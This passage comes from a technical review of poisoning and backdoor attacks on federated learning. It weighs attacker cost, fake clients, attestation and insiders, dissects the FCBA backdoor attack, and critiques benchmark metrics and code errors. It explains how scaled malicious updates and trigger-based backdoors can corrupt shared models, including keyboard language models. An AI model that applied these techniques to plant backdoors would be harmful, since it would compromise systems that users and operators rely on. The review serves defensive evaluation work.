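| Resample labels | yes, with enough examples | yes, with enough examples | yes, but fake clients have no data of their own | yes, with access to the records | on clients they simulate |
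| Estimate the population's labels | only from outside statistics | rarely | yes, if the clients pool the models they receive | yes, with access to the models | yes |

The table assumes that clients receive the global model, train it locally and can run modified software without being rejected. Estimating the population's labels usually requires the global models from before and after a round, and a single phone almost never has both.

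An attacker with more access in one respect does not always have more in another. For example, a hospital clerk who can edit patient records may influence every training round but have no more control over the learning rate than someone typing on a phone.

### The number of devices an outsider could hold

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on at most about 0.1% of the clients in a cross-device system, or the updates of at most about 0.01%. They based these limits on surveys and on discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop, so the figures are expert judgement rather than counts of devices that attackers have compromised.

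Shejwalkar and colleagues' case is mainly about cost. An attacker who buys phones pays about $25 for each one and then needs full control of the phone's software to poison updates. The attacker could instead pay for access to a large undetected botnet or build a new one. Upkeep adds to the cost, because the attacker has to stay hidden from anti-malware and anti-abuse services and may need a team of engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. The researchers point out that such a team could turn to bank fraud, advertising fraud or ransomware instead.

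These costs depend on the size of the system, which a percentage doesn't show. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.5 million phones were available at some point while Google trained a Japanese language model for its Gboard keyboard. The table converts shares of three populations into numbers of devices and gives the cost of buying them at $25 each.

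| Share of clients | One million clients | 35.5 million clients | One billion clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 ($2,500) | 3,550 ($89,000) | 100,000 ($2.5 million) |
| 0.1% | 1,000 ($25,000) | 35,500 ($890,000) | 1 million ($25 million) |
| 1% | 10,000 ($250,000) | 355,000 ($8.9 million) | 10 million ($250 million) |
| 25% | 250,000 ($6.3 million) | 8.9 million ($222 million) | 250 million ($6.3 billion) |

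The ceilings are most realistic for the largest systems. To control 0.01% of a billion clients, an attacker must keep 100,000 phones charged, connected and undetected. In a system with a million clients, the same share is 100 phones, which many individuals could afford. An attacker with $25,000 to spend on phones could control 1,000, ten times the ceiling.

The ceiling for data poisoning also means something different from the ceiling for model poisoning, because a data poisoner needs no malware. If 35,500 people agreed to type the same phrase into their keyboards, they would make up 0.1% of the Japanese population without anyone breaking into a phone. The cost of such a campaign would depend little on what phones cost.

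Researchers describing a practical attacker still disagree widely about what share of clients could be malicious. Chen and colleagues allow 1% to 10%, which is 10 to 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow. One percent is a single client in a simulation with 100 clients, but 10 million in a system with a billion. Some recent attack papers go higher. *XFED* (2026) tests shares from 1% to 30%. Its cross-device simulation has 10,000 clients, so 30% is 3,000 devices, while 0.01% would be a single attacker. Against one defence, SignGuard, the paper's measure of damage rises from 22 when 5% of clients are malicious to 73 at 20%.

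Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that, in a large system, an attacker who controls a double-digit percentage of clients is more plausibly an insider at the app's maker than the owner of a botnet. Such an insider could probably control the training server as well, which would put them outside the usual threat model, where the server is honest and only clients misbehave. This argument is strong for an app with a billion users, but weaker for a system that has a few thousand clients or lets an attacker register any number of fake ones.

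### Accuracy at those percentages

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both ceilings against a server that takes a plain average of updates and sets no limit on them. They used FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and Purchase (shopping histories).

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
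| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered the models' accuracy by at most two percentage points. Model poisoning did more damage with a tenth as many malicious clients, but never lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in production. They attribute this to the server sampling clients for each round, since most rounds include no attacker when so few clients are malicious.

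The numbers are less reliable than the conclusion suggests. For FEMNIST, the figures above come from the paper's introduction and give a loss of ten points for model poisoning and two for data poisoning, but its detailed results give about two and five. The simulated populations are also small for such percentages. 0.01% of the clients is 3.4 clients for FEMNIST (34,000 in total), half a client for Purchase (5,000), and a tenth of a client for CIFAR-10 (1,000). The experiments must have represented these shares in some other way, perhaps as a small chance of an attack in each round.

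A bigger problem is that the reported accuracy is the highest the model reached in any round. A FEMNIST run selects 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so if 0.01% of clients are malicious, it would include about 2.5 malicious updates on average, and at least one in about 92% of runs. The attacker multiplies its update by an enormous constant, such as 10²⁰. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that one such update completely poisons the model and stops any further learning. Yet a model that reached 73% before the attacker's first turn would still score 73%, even if it was useless from then on. The results are therefore relevant to an operator who keeps earlier versions of the model and can recognise the best one, but they do not show that the final version would work.

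The same reservation hardly applies to the data-poisoning column, because those attackers cannot ruin the model in one step. If anything, the test favored them, since each malicious client held 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples, while an average honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The damage was smaller when malicious clients held amounts of poisoned data that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

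All of these attacks are untargeted, so the results may not hold for backdoors, which can succeed without lowering ordinary accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that flipping labels can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, while an untargeted label-flipping attack has no effect even on an unprotected system. Bagdasaryan and colleagues installed a backdoor with a single scaled update.

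### One modified client and no limit

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reject the reasoning from small percentages because they hold that security concerns the worst case. A single compromised client, they argue, can badly damage the model if the server selects it near the end of training, when honest clients have no time left to repair the damage. In their view, plain averaging is not robust even though this seldom happens.

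An attacker can also increase the chance of taking part late in training by using more than one phone. Each training round of the Japanese model included about 6,500 of the 35.5 million phones. If all of them had been equally likely to take part, a given phone would have had a 2% chance of being included in the last 100 rounds. With 100 phones, the chance that at least one was included would have been about 84%. Those 100 phones would cost $2,500 and make up 0.0003% of the population, far below either ceiling.

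This calculation covers only the chance of taking part, not how much one update can change the model. If the server clips updates, one phone among 6,500 can move the model by at most 1/6,500 of the permitted length. Without a limit, one phone can move the model by any amount.

Cao and Gong agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that one unrestricted update can ruin a model trained by plain averaging. They disagree about whether an unlikely failure counts against the system. Clipping updates is a simple defense for an operator. A threat model can reasonably include a single scaled injection by an outsider if the server neither clips updates nor keeps modified clients out, and it should state both conditions.

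### Fake clients

The cost estimates so far are based on every malicious client being a real device. Cao and Gong instead assume that the attacker creates fake clients, which hold no genuine data and run on the attacker's own computers. One machine can simulate many phones, so each additional client costs very little.

Their attacker knows nothing about the system except the global models that its fake clients receive. It picks a useless model w′, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

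Δ = λ(w′ − wₜ)

with a large λ. This is the formula for model replacement with a broken model as the target in place of a backdoored one. Because w′ stays the same throughout training, the updates keep pulling the global model towards one point. Cao and Gong suggest that a backdoored model could take the place of the useless one, but they did not test this.

The simulation had 1,000 genuine clients, all of which took part in every round by default. Adding ten fake clients (1%) made plain averaging produce a model no better than random guessing. Fake clients that sent only amplified noise had the same effect, so the result owes more to the lack of a limit on update size than to the attack itself. The trimmed mean was harder to attack. On the Purchase data, 100 fake clients lowered its accuracy by 32 points and 250 lowered it by 49, whereas 100 using simpler methods lowered it by at most four.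 When the server also clipped updates, the best accuracy it could reach on pictures of clothing was 68% under attack, compared with 85% without an attack.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) identifies a weakness in that method. In a test with one fake client for every five genuine ones, the fake updates reversed direction in more than 35% of the parameters from one round to the next, so they partly cancelled out. The paper's alternative attack pushes each parameter in the same direction throughout training. It defeated eight defences without any knowledge of honest clients' data or the server's rule. But the effect builds up over many rounds, so an attacker who participates only once gains nothing from it.

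*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) offers an explanation for why researchers disagree so much about what share of clients an attacker can realistically control. One line of work assumes that attackers compromise less than 1% of genuine clients, which suits well-protected systems such as Gboard and Siri. Another assumes that more than 10% of clients are fake, which suits applications that are built on insecure platforms or that draw their clients from a social network with many fake accounts. Either assumption is misleading when applied to the other kind of system.

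They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients. To compare costs, they assume that access to a device in a botnet costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the target application. A fake client then costs $1, since any device will do, and a real client costs $100. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained with 1,000 clients, for two server rules and two shares of malicious clients.

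| Attacker's clients | Cost at 10% malicious | Accuracy with clipping | Cost at 20% malicious | Accuracy with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fake | $112 | 52.5% | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 genuine, the rest fake | $111 | 49.5% | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 genuine, the rest fake | $300 | 46.2% | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 genuine, the rest fake | $500 | 44.8% | $500 | 11.5% |
| All genuine | $10,000 | 41.7% | $20,000 | 10.6% |

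Shejwalkar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.6% with clipping and 84.2% with the median when there was no attack. They used the same number of clients but somewhat more evenly distributed data. Random guessing would score 10%.

Under median aggregation, one genuine client accounted for most of the difference between an attacker who spent $251 and one who spent $20,000. The client's data gave the attacker representative examples, which it could use to estimate what honest updates look like and shape its own accordingly. The sample was still thin, with no pictures from three of the ten classes and only one of an airplane. The result suggests that a threat model should count the clients that send malicious updates separately from the clients whose data the attacker has seen.

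The dollar figures assume a price of $1 per fake client, leave out upkeep, and apply to a population of 1,000. To make up 10% of the clients alongside 35.5 million genuine phones, an attacker would need about 3.9 million fake clients. A well-funded group could afford this at $1 each, but the operator would have to overlook 3.9 million new clients.

### Checking which software a client runs

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker has no fake clients. They argue that if an attacker can control millions of fake accounts, the operator should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning. The main such check is remote attestation, in which a device gives the server evidence that it is genuine and runs the approved software.

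Google used attestation early on. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) explain that phones take part anonymously, so the server cannot rely on the user's identity and instead uses Android's attestation to admit only genuine devices and applications. They claim only "some protection" against compromised devices, and they leave one threat open, "content farms using uncompromised phones". Someone who fills ordinary phones with misleading data passes attestation because the device and the app are genuine. Attestation therefore works against the second and third attackers in the table of access, but not against the first.

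An operator can also limit how much each device contributes. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes a way to do this without identifying anyone. One party validates the device and limits how often it can contribute, another issues tokens for a particular task, and the servers accept contributions that carry a valid token. With such a limit, an attacker who wants 1,000 contributions in a short time needs many devices, such as phones, rather than just many running programs.

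In some systems, "attestation" refers to a check on the server rather than on clients. In Meta's system, *Papaya* (2021), a phone refuses to take part unless protected hardware on the server can prove that it runs the published aggregation program. This protects users' privacy but does not stop a modified client from sending a poisoned update.

Trusted hardware on the client's side could give stronger evidence. It runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot alter, and lets others verify which program is running. According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL system can run training this way at each participant, so the server validates the code before accepting an update. They caution that current trusted hardware has known limitations. Of the 14 platforms surveyed by Chen and colleagues, only Huawei's is listed as having trusted hardware, as a privacy feature.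 That count does not cover attestation by a phone's operating system, which an app can use with any training platform.

*SoK: When FL Clients Cannot Train* (2026) surveys designs in which weak devices delegate their training to another machine. It points out that in one design, trusted hardware should ensure that the training program runs correctly, but nothing separately ensures that the program received the authorised data, so a verified program can still run on the wrong data. The evidence for this design came only from simulation.

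Other projects let anyone enrol. Several groups now train language models over the internet on volunteers' computers, which exchange updates much as federated clients do. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports a live run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, open to contributors without registration or approval. The system scored contributions and rewarded good ones. This gave participants a financial reason to improve their own implementation, so modified software was expected and did not indicate an attack. *Covenant-72B* (2026) used the same scoring mechanism for a model with 72 billion parameters. In a similar setting, *Agora* (2026) instead verifies that a computer runs an unmodified build of the client before admitting it. An attacker who modifies the client to control local training would therefore violate Agora's admission requirement, but would be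 an ordinary participant in the 2025 run.

### Training that has left the phone

Google has moved some Gboard training off the phone. Daly and colleagues describe the system, now in production, in which phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates. Programs inside trusted hardware on the server side decrypt the examples and do all the training. Before uploading, a phone can check which programs may ever process its data, because Google has to list them in a public log.

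Daly and colleagues present this as a gain in privacy, accuracy and speed, but it also removes most of what a modified client could do, leaving its owner with roughly the powers of a user who edits data. Someone who alters the app may still be able to upload invented examples. They cannot set the learning rate, train towards another objective or scale an update, because the phone does not produce updates. The phone also no longer needs the global model each round, so the attacker loses the usual way of estimating the population's labels.

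In other respects the new system makes things easier for an attacker. The attacker can read the training program in the public log, apart from parameters the operator supplies at run time, and so has to guess less about how the server trains. The attacker can also be surer of taking part once. Under the old system, 3,000 rounds of training used only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones, and it favored phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used every one. The attacker still can't choose the round, because the program on the server sets the schedule.

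The same paper gives rare figures on how often a real phone takes part. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system used any one phone at most eight times, with at least 561 rounds between turns. The new system used a phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The assumption that an attacker's client gets only one turn is therefore nearly accurate for cross-device training. The figures also imply a minimum number of phones for attacks that need consecutive rounds. The Chameleon experiments, for example, had a malicious client in each of 230 consecutive rounds. Under either system, that would take at least 230 phones, even if the server happened to pick them one after another.

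These numbers are for one company's keyboard. The new system has so far trained models with up to 10 million parameters. Many other deployments still train on the device, where a modified client can control its local training.

### When every participant is an insider

In cross-silo training, there is little difference between an outsider and an insider. Each participant, such as a hospital or bank, receives the global model, often in every round, and trains it on computers it administers. An attacker who works there does not need to wait to be selected or to buy anything.

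Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless call model poisoning impractical among institutions. An outside attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital whose software is professionally maintained and remain there for a long time. They contrast this with the large data breaches in the news, in which attackers steal information quickly but do not change the infrastructure. A dishonest institution would breach its contract and, if it hacked the others, could face criminal charges.

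This reasoning is convincing for strangers and for institutions that act as a whole, but less so for a single employee. A data engineer at a participating hospital already has the access that an outsider would have to gain, and the contract between the hospitals deters the hospital more directly than the engineer. An employee's job determines whether they can set the learning rate or only edit records, so the threat model should specify the job.

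Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning in this setting, with 50 institutions that each collect data from many users. A small share of the users supplied poisoned data, each up to 100 times the average amount. The attacks had no noticeable effect, even with plain averaging, whether these users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. But one institution among 50 supplies only 2% of the updates, while one hospital in a network of five supplies 20%, so the honest majority that protected the model in the test would be much smaller there. The attacks were again untargeted.

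*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests an enrolment registry that admits only hospitals with approved credentials. During training, the registry rejected all 385 attempts by fake clients to authorise themselves and all 15,785 of their attempts to register an update. But a credential doesn't show whether an update is harmful, so a hospital with valid credentials could still send a poisoned one. The server therefore still needs to limit what each member can do.

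Trusted hardware of the kind OpenFL supports would further limit an institutional insider, because altered training software would fail its check. The insider could still change the records before training. That access would be enough for the attack in *BadFU*, which poisons local examples and does not tamper with the update.

### Insiders at the operator

An employee of the operator can meet every assumption in the table of access except direct control over honest clients' data. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) points out that a malicious operator could simulate many users with data of its own choosing. The paper treats this as a privacy risk, because the simulated users' contributions make a real user's easier to isolate, but the operator could also give the simulated users poisoned data with any mix of labels.

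An insider would seldom need to insert a backdoor by submitting malicious updates for averaging. Someone who can change the global model on the server can add the backdoor directly, and someone who can change the client app can alter the training on every phone at once.

The new Gboard system makes some of this harder. Daly and colleagues tie each upload to a published program, so an operator's employee cannot secretly run a different one on the users' data. The employee can still supply parameters at run time, and the finished model leaves the protected hardware unencrypted. Anyone who handles it on the way to the phones could replace it, and defences against malicious clients would not detect the replacement.

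## Checking a published threat model: a worked example

The full-combination backdoor attack (FCBA) by Liu, Zhang and colleagues is a good test case because they call its threat model "very practical" and its single-shot setting "more pragmatic" than repeated attacks. FCBA extends the distributed backdoor attack. The attacker divides a trigger of white pixels into four blocks and gives each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three of them. There are 14 such combinations (4 + 6 + 4), so the attacker needs 14 clients. Each client adds its blocks to some of its training images, labels those images with the target class and submits one scaled update. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker uses all four blocks together, a pattern no client has trained on. Liu and colleagues argue that the overlapping combinations teach the model how the blocks relate, which makes the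 backdoor harder for honest training to erase.

### The assumptions one by one

The table compares the written threat model with the experiments.

| Assumption | Stated in the paper | Used in the experiments | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | a lasting backdoor | one target class per dataset | anyone who can later add the trigger to an input |
| Knowledge | "fully informed" attacker | a scaling factor based on the server's settings | an insider at the operator, or an outsider who guesses well |
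| Malicious clients | 14, one per combination | 14 of 100 | a holder of many clients |
| Participation | one update per malicious client, no influence on the server | one malicious client in each of 14 scheduled rounds | someone who controls selection |
| Timing | after convergence | from round 2, 154 or 314, depending on the dataset | someone who can follow the model's progress |
| Scaling | yes | factor of 100 | owners of modified clients, if the server sets no limit |
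| Local training | full control, adjustable every round | learning rate of 0.05 for 6 or 10 passes (honest clients: 0.1 for 1 or 2) | owners of modified clients |
| Local data | full control | trigger on 2 to 4 of every 64 images | anyone who can edit the data |
| Server rule | averaging | averaging, plus tests with clipping and noise | not up to the attacker |

Liu and colleagues justify the "fully informed" attacker with Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. This is sensible advice for designing a defence, but it is not evidence that a real attacker would know the server's settings.

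On MNIST, the attack begins in round 2, supposedly after convergence, but a model trained from scratch could hardly have converged by then with a server learning rate of 0.1. The researchers may have started from a pretrained model and counted rounds from there.

### Would the server select these clients?

Liu and colleagues' attack schedule depends on unlikely client selections, which is their own objection to repeated attacks. The server selects ten of the 100 clients per round, but on CIFAR-10 the 14 injections start in round 314 and end in round 340, which fits one injection every second round.

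Under the strictest reading, each of the 14 rounds must include exactly one malicious client, and a different one each time. The probability is

0.372¹⁴ × 14!/14¹⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in 130 billion. Here 0.372 is the chance that exactly one of the ten selected clients is malicious, and the fraction is the chance that the 14 malicious clients are all different.

The attacker can relax these conditions. A malicious client can send an honest update when it is not its turn, so extra malicious clients in a round don't disrupt the attack, and the 14 clients can attack in any order. There are 14! orders, and each occurs with probability 0.1¹⁴. The chance that at least one occurs is therefore at most 14! × 0.1¹⁴, or about 0.09%.

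The published schedule is unrealistic, but it is probably not essential to the result. Suppose the server selects clients at random, and the attacker's 14 clients agree that one of them attacks whenever the server selects any that have not yet done so. All 14 would then finish in 38 rounds on average, compared with 27 in the experiment. Liu and colleagues found that the interval between injections made little difference, so the attack might work almost as well under random selection. The clients would have to coordinate during the round, because the server would select two or more of them in 42% of rounds. The researchers could test whether the schedule matters by repeating the experiment with random selection.

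The number of clients is a more serious problem. Fourteen percent is above the 1% to 10% that Chen and colleagues consider practical. In a system that selects 1,000 of a million phones per round, the attacker would need only 14 phones to send one update each, but all 14 would be selected only after about 3,250 rounds on average. Honest training would have most of that time to erase the first injections. To finish in about 38 rounds, the attacker would need roughly 460 phones and would have to have each one use whichever combination came next.

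Triggers with more blocks require many more clients. A trigger with m blocks has 2ᵐ − 2 combinations, so five blocks require 30 clients, six require 62, and seven require 126, which is more than the whole simulation contains. *SADBA*, a later paper on distributed backdoors, similarly objects that FCBA is mainly applicable to small-scale federated learning, because small triggers have less effect in large systems and larger triggers require exponentially more clients.

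### Scaling and the server's defences

FCBA sets its scaling factor to n/η, where η is the server's learning rate of 0.1, but the paper does not define n. If n is the number of clients selected per round, which is ten, the factor is 100, as in the experiments. If n is the total number of clients, which is 100, full replacement would require a factor of 1,000, and a factor of 100 would move the model only a tenth of the way to the attacker's model.

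Main-task accuracy fell during the injections and recovered afterwards. With very large factors, it temporarily dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing. An operator who tests the model after every round could notice such a drop without inspecting individual updates.

Liu and colleagues test clipping and added noise, but not robust aggregation or anomaly detection, which they consider infeasible in federated learning. In the clipping test, malicious clients skip the official clipping step but keep their updates within its limit.

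A lower clipping limit weakened the backdoor and had little effect on main-task accuracy. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this kind of defence is ineffective against FCBA. Their evidence supports that conclusion better for noise, which reduced both the attack's success and main-task accuracy. The clipping result suggests that an operator could weaken the attack with little loss of main-task accuracy, which agrees with the benchmark results on clipping and single-shot attacks described earlier.

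### What the comparison holds equal

Liu and colleagues compare FCBA with the distributed backdoor attack, adjusting both so that they poison the same number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the calculation is:

| | Poisoned images per batch | Average blocks per image | Poisoned rounds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCBA | 2 | 2 | 14 | 56 |
| Distributed attack | 14 | 1 | 4 | 56 |

This equalises the pixels but not the attackers' resources, since FCBA still has 14 clients and 14 scaled updates against four of each.

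After 120 rounds without an attack, FCBA's success rate was 99.52% on MNIST and 79.52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.64% and 70.72% for the distributed attack. Each figure comes from a single round, and the paper does not report variation between runs. The 35-point gap on MNIST is unlikely to be ordinary fluctuation, but the nine-point gap on CIFAR-10 could be, since success rates on that dataset fluctuated widely in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

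### Reporting success over a window

Chen and colleagues give formulas for the average and variation of the attack success rate over the last 10% of training rounds. If that window contains W rounds and aₜ is the success rate in round t, the two measures are

BSA = (1/W) Σ aₜ

BSV = √[(1/W) Σ (aₜ − BSA)²]

BSA stands for backdoor specificity accuracy. BSV is called a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation, in percentage points. The published formulas also sum one round too many. With 500 training rounds, they add up rounds 450 to 500, which is 51 rounds, and divide by 50. A backdoor that always worked would then score 102%. Starting the sum one round later fixes this.

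An attack's effect on ordinary accuracy can be measured over the same window. For backdoors, Chen and colleagues report the average main-task accuracy and its variation. For untargeted attacks, they report the average (BDA) and variation (BDV) of the per-round difference in accuracy between a normally trained model and the poisoned one.

Suppose two backdoor attacks have these success rates in the last ten rounds of training:

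- **Attack A:** 78, 81, 80, 79, 82, 80, 79, 81, 80, 80
- **Attack B:** 20, 95, 10, 60, 90, 5, 70, 15, 55, 80

Suppose also that the model's main-task accuracy would average 86% without an attack, and that it averages 85% under A and 78% under B.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the final round | 80% | 80% |
| Highest success | 82% | 95% |
| Average success (BSA) | 80% | 50% |
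| Variation (BSV) | 1.1 points | 32.9 points |
| Loss of main-task accuracy | 1 point | 8 points |

A is more reliable than B across these ten rounds, although the two perform equally well in the final round and B has the higher peak success rate. Reliability matters because the attacker usually cannot choose which round's model the operator releases. A's backdoor would work about 80% of the time in whichever model the operator released, while B's could work anywhere from 5% to 95% of the time. B would also be easier to notice because it reduces ordinary accuracy more.

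Lifespan needs a precise definition when success fluctuates. Dao and colleagues count the rounds after an attack in which success "remains above" 50%. If the attack ended just before these ten rounds, A's lifespan would be at least ten. B's would be zero if the count stops at the first failure, but six if it includes every round above 50%. The lifespan of a backdoor that fades and then recovers, as some did on CIFAR-10, could therefore vary widely with the counting rule.

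For a single-shot attack, the averaging window should also be placed relative to the last injection, because an average over the final 10% of training may give little information about a much earlier attack. For example, Liu and colleagues could replace their value for round 120 after the attack with an average over rounds 111 to 120, and also report the highest success rate and the lowest main-task accuracy during the injections.

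BSV measures variation within one training run, so it cannot show whether the whole run was lucky. To find out, researchers have to repeat the training with different random selections of clients and divisions of the data.

### What reviews and benchmarks found

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, reviewed the experimental setups of 50 defence papers. Chen and colleagues cite its finding that about 40% of earlier work used FedSGD, an older training method, although most companies use FedAvg. FedSGD converges more slowly, which gives an attacker more time to poison the model. In their later study, Khan and colleagues identified six common pitfalls. About 30% of the defence papers they surveyed tested only on MNIST, where models are unusually hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

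Benchmarks have since made it easier to compare methods under the same conditions. FLPoison, from *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025), tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two levels of difference between clients' data, a total of 2,040 settings. BackFed, by Dao and colleagues, adds language tasks and datasets divided naturally by user. It also trains clients in parallel, which made it more than seven times as fast as FLPoison in a test with 100 clients per round. Faster simulations make it more practical to repeat each experiment and report how much the results vary.

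Dao and colleagues also examined the published code of several attacks. In the later version of their paper, they write that errors in that code "artificially inflate" the attacks' reported performance.

Image software usually rescales pixel values before passing them to the model, a step called normalisation. A real attacker can only alter the picture before this step, but Dao and colleagues found that most attacks added their triggers after it. Suppose normalisation subtracts 0.5 from each value and divides by 0.5, so that a range of 0 to 1 becomes −1 to 1. A trigger added afterwards with a value of 2 corresponds to a brightness of 1.5 in the original picture, which is impossible because the maximum is 1. Even if the values are possible, the experiment may test a different trigger from the one the paper describes.

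The code for A3FL, which optimises its trigger, let the optimiser search pixel values from −2 to 2, a range four times as wide as the valid range of 0 to 1. The valid range depends on how the software normalises its images, so a reviewer should convert the poisoned images back to ordinary pixel values before checking them.

The Neurotoxin experiments used the **same data for poisoning and testing**. Their image test also used a single source class and a single target class, while most other studies try to make the model classify images from every class as the target class. Neurotoxin's success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of most other studies.

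Errors can also weaken the defence in an experiment. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, miscalculated the distances that the detector DeepSight uses to group updates. The error made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious updates, so the attack looked harder to detect than it was.

Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, BackFed, may also contain errors, for example in where it places triggers or how it tunes a detector. When a benchmark contradicts the original paper, a reviewer should compare both versions of the code before deciding which result to trust.

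### Questions for a reviewer

1. How many clients does the attacker control, and how many are there in total?
2. How many malicious updates reach the server, and in which rounds? Include any helpful updates sent before the injection.
3. Would random selection produce that schedule? If not, does the attack still work when clients wait their turn?
4. How much weight does the server give one update, and how does the attacker know what scaling factor to use?
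5. Which local settings differ from those of honest clients, and would the attacker need modified software to change them?
6. Where does the attacker get its extra data, its copies of the global model and its knowledge of other clients?
7. Does the attack survive a simple limit on the length of updates, enforced by the server?
8. Do the compared attacks have the same number of clients, malicious updates and poisoned examples? How often does the trigger fool a model that nobody has poisoned?
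9. Do the results include averages over several rounds and several runs, the variation in both, and the time since the last injection?
10. How far does main-task accuracy fall during the attack, as well as at the end of training?
11. Does the code add the trigger before normalisation, keep pixels within the valid range and test on new images?
12. Who could meet all of these conditions at once, and would that person have an easier way to do the same damage?
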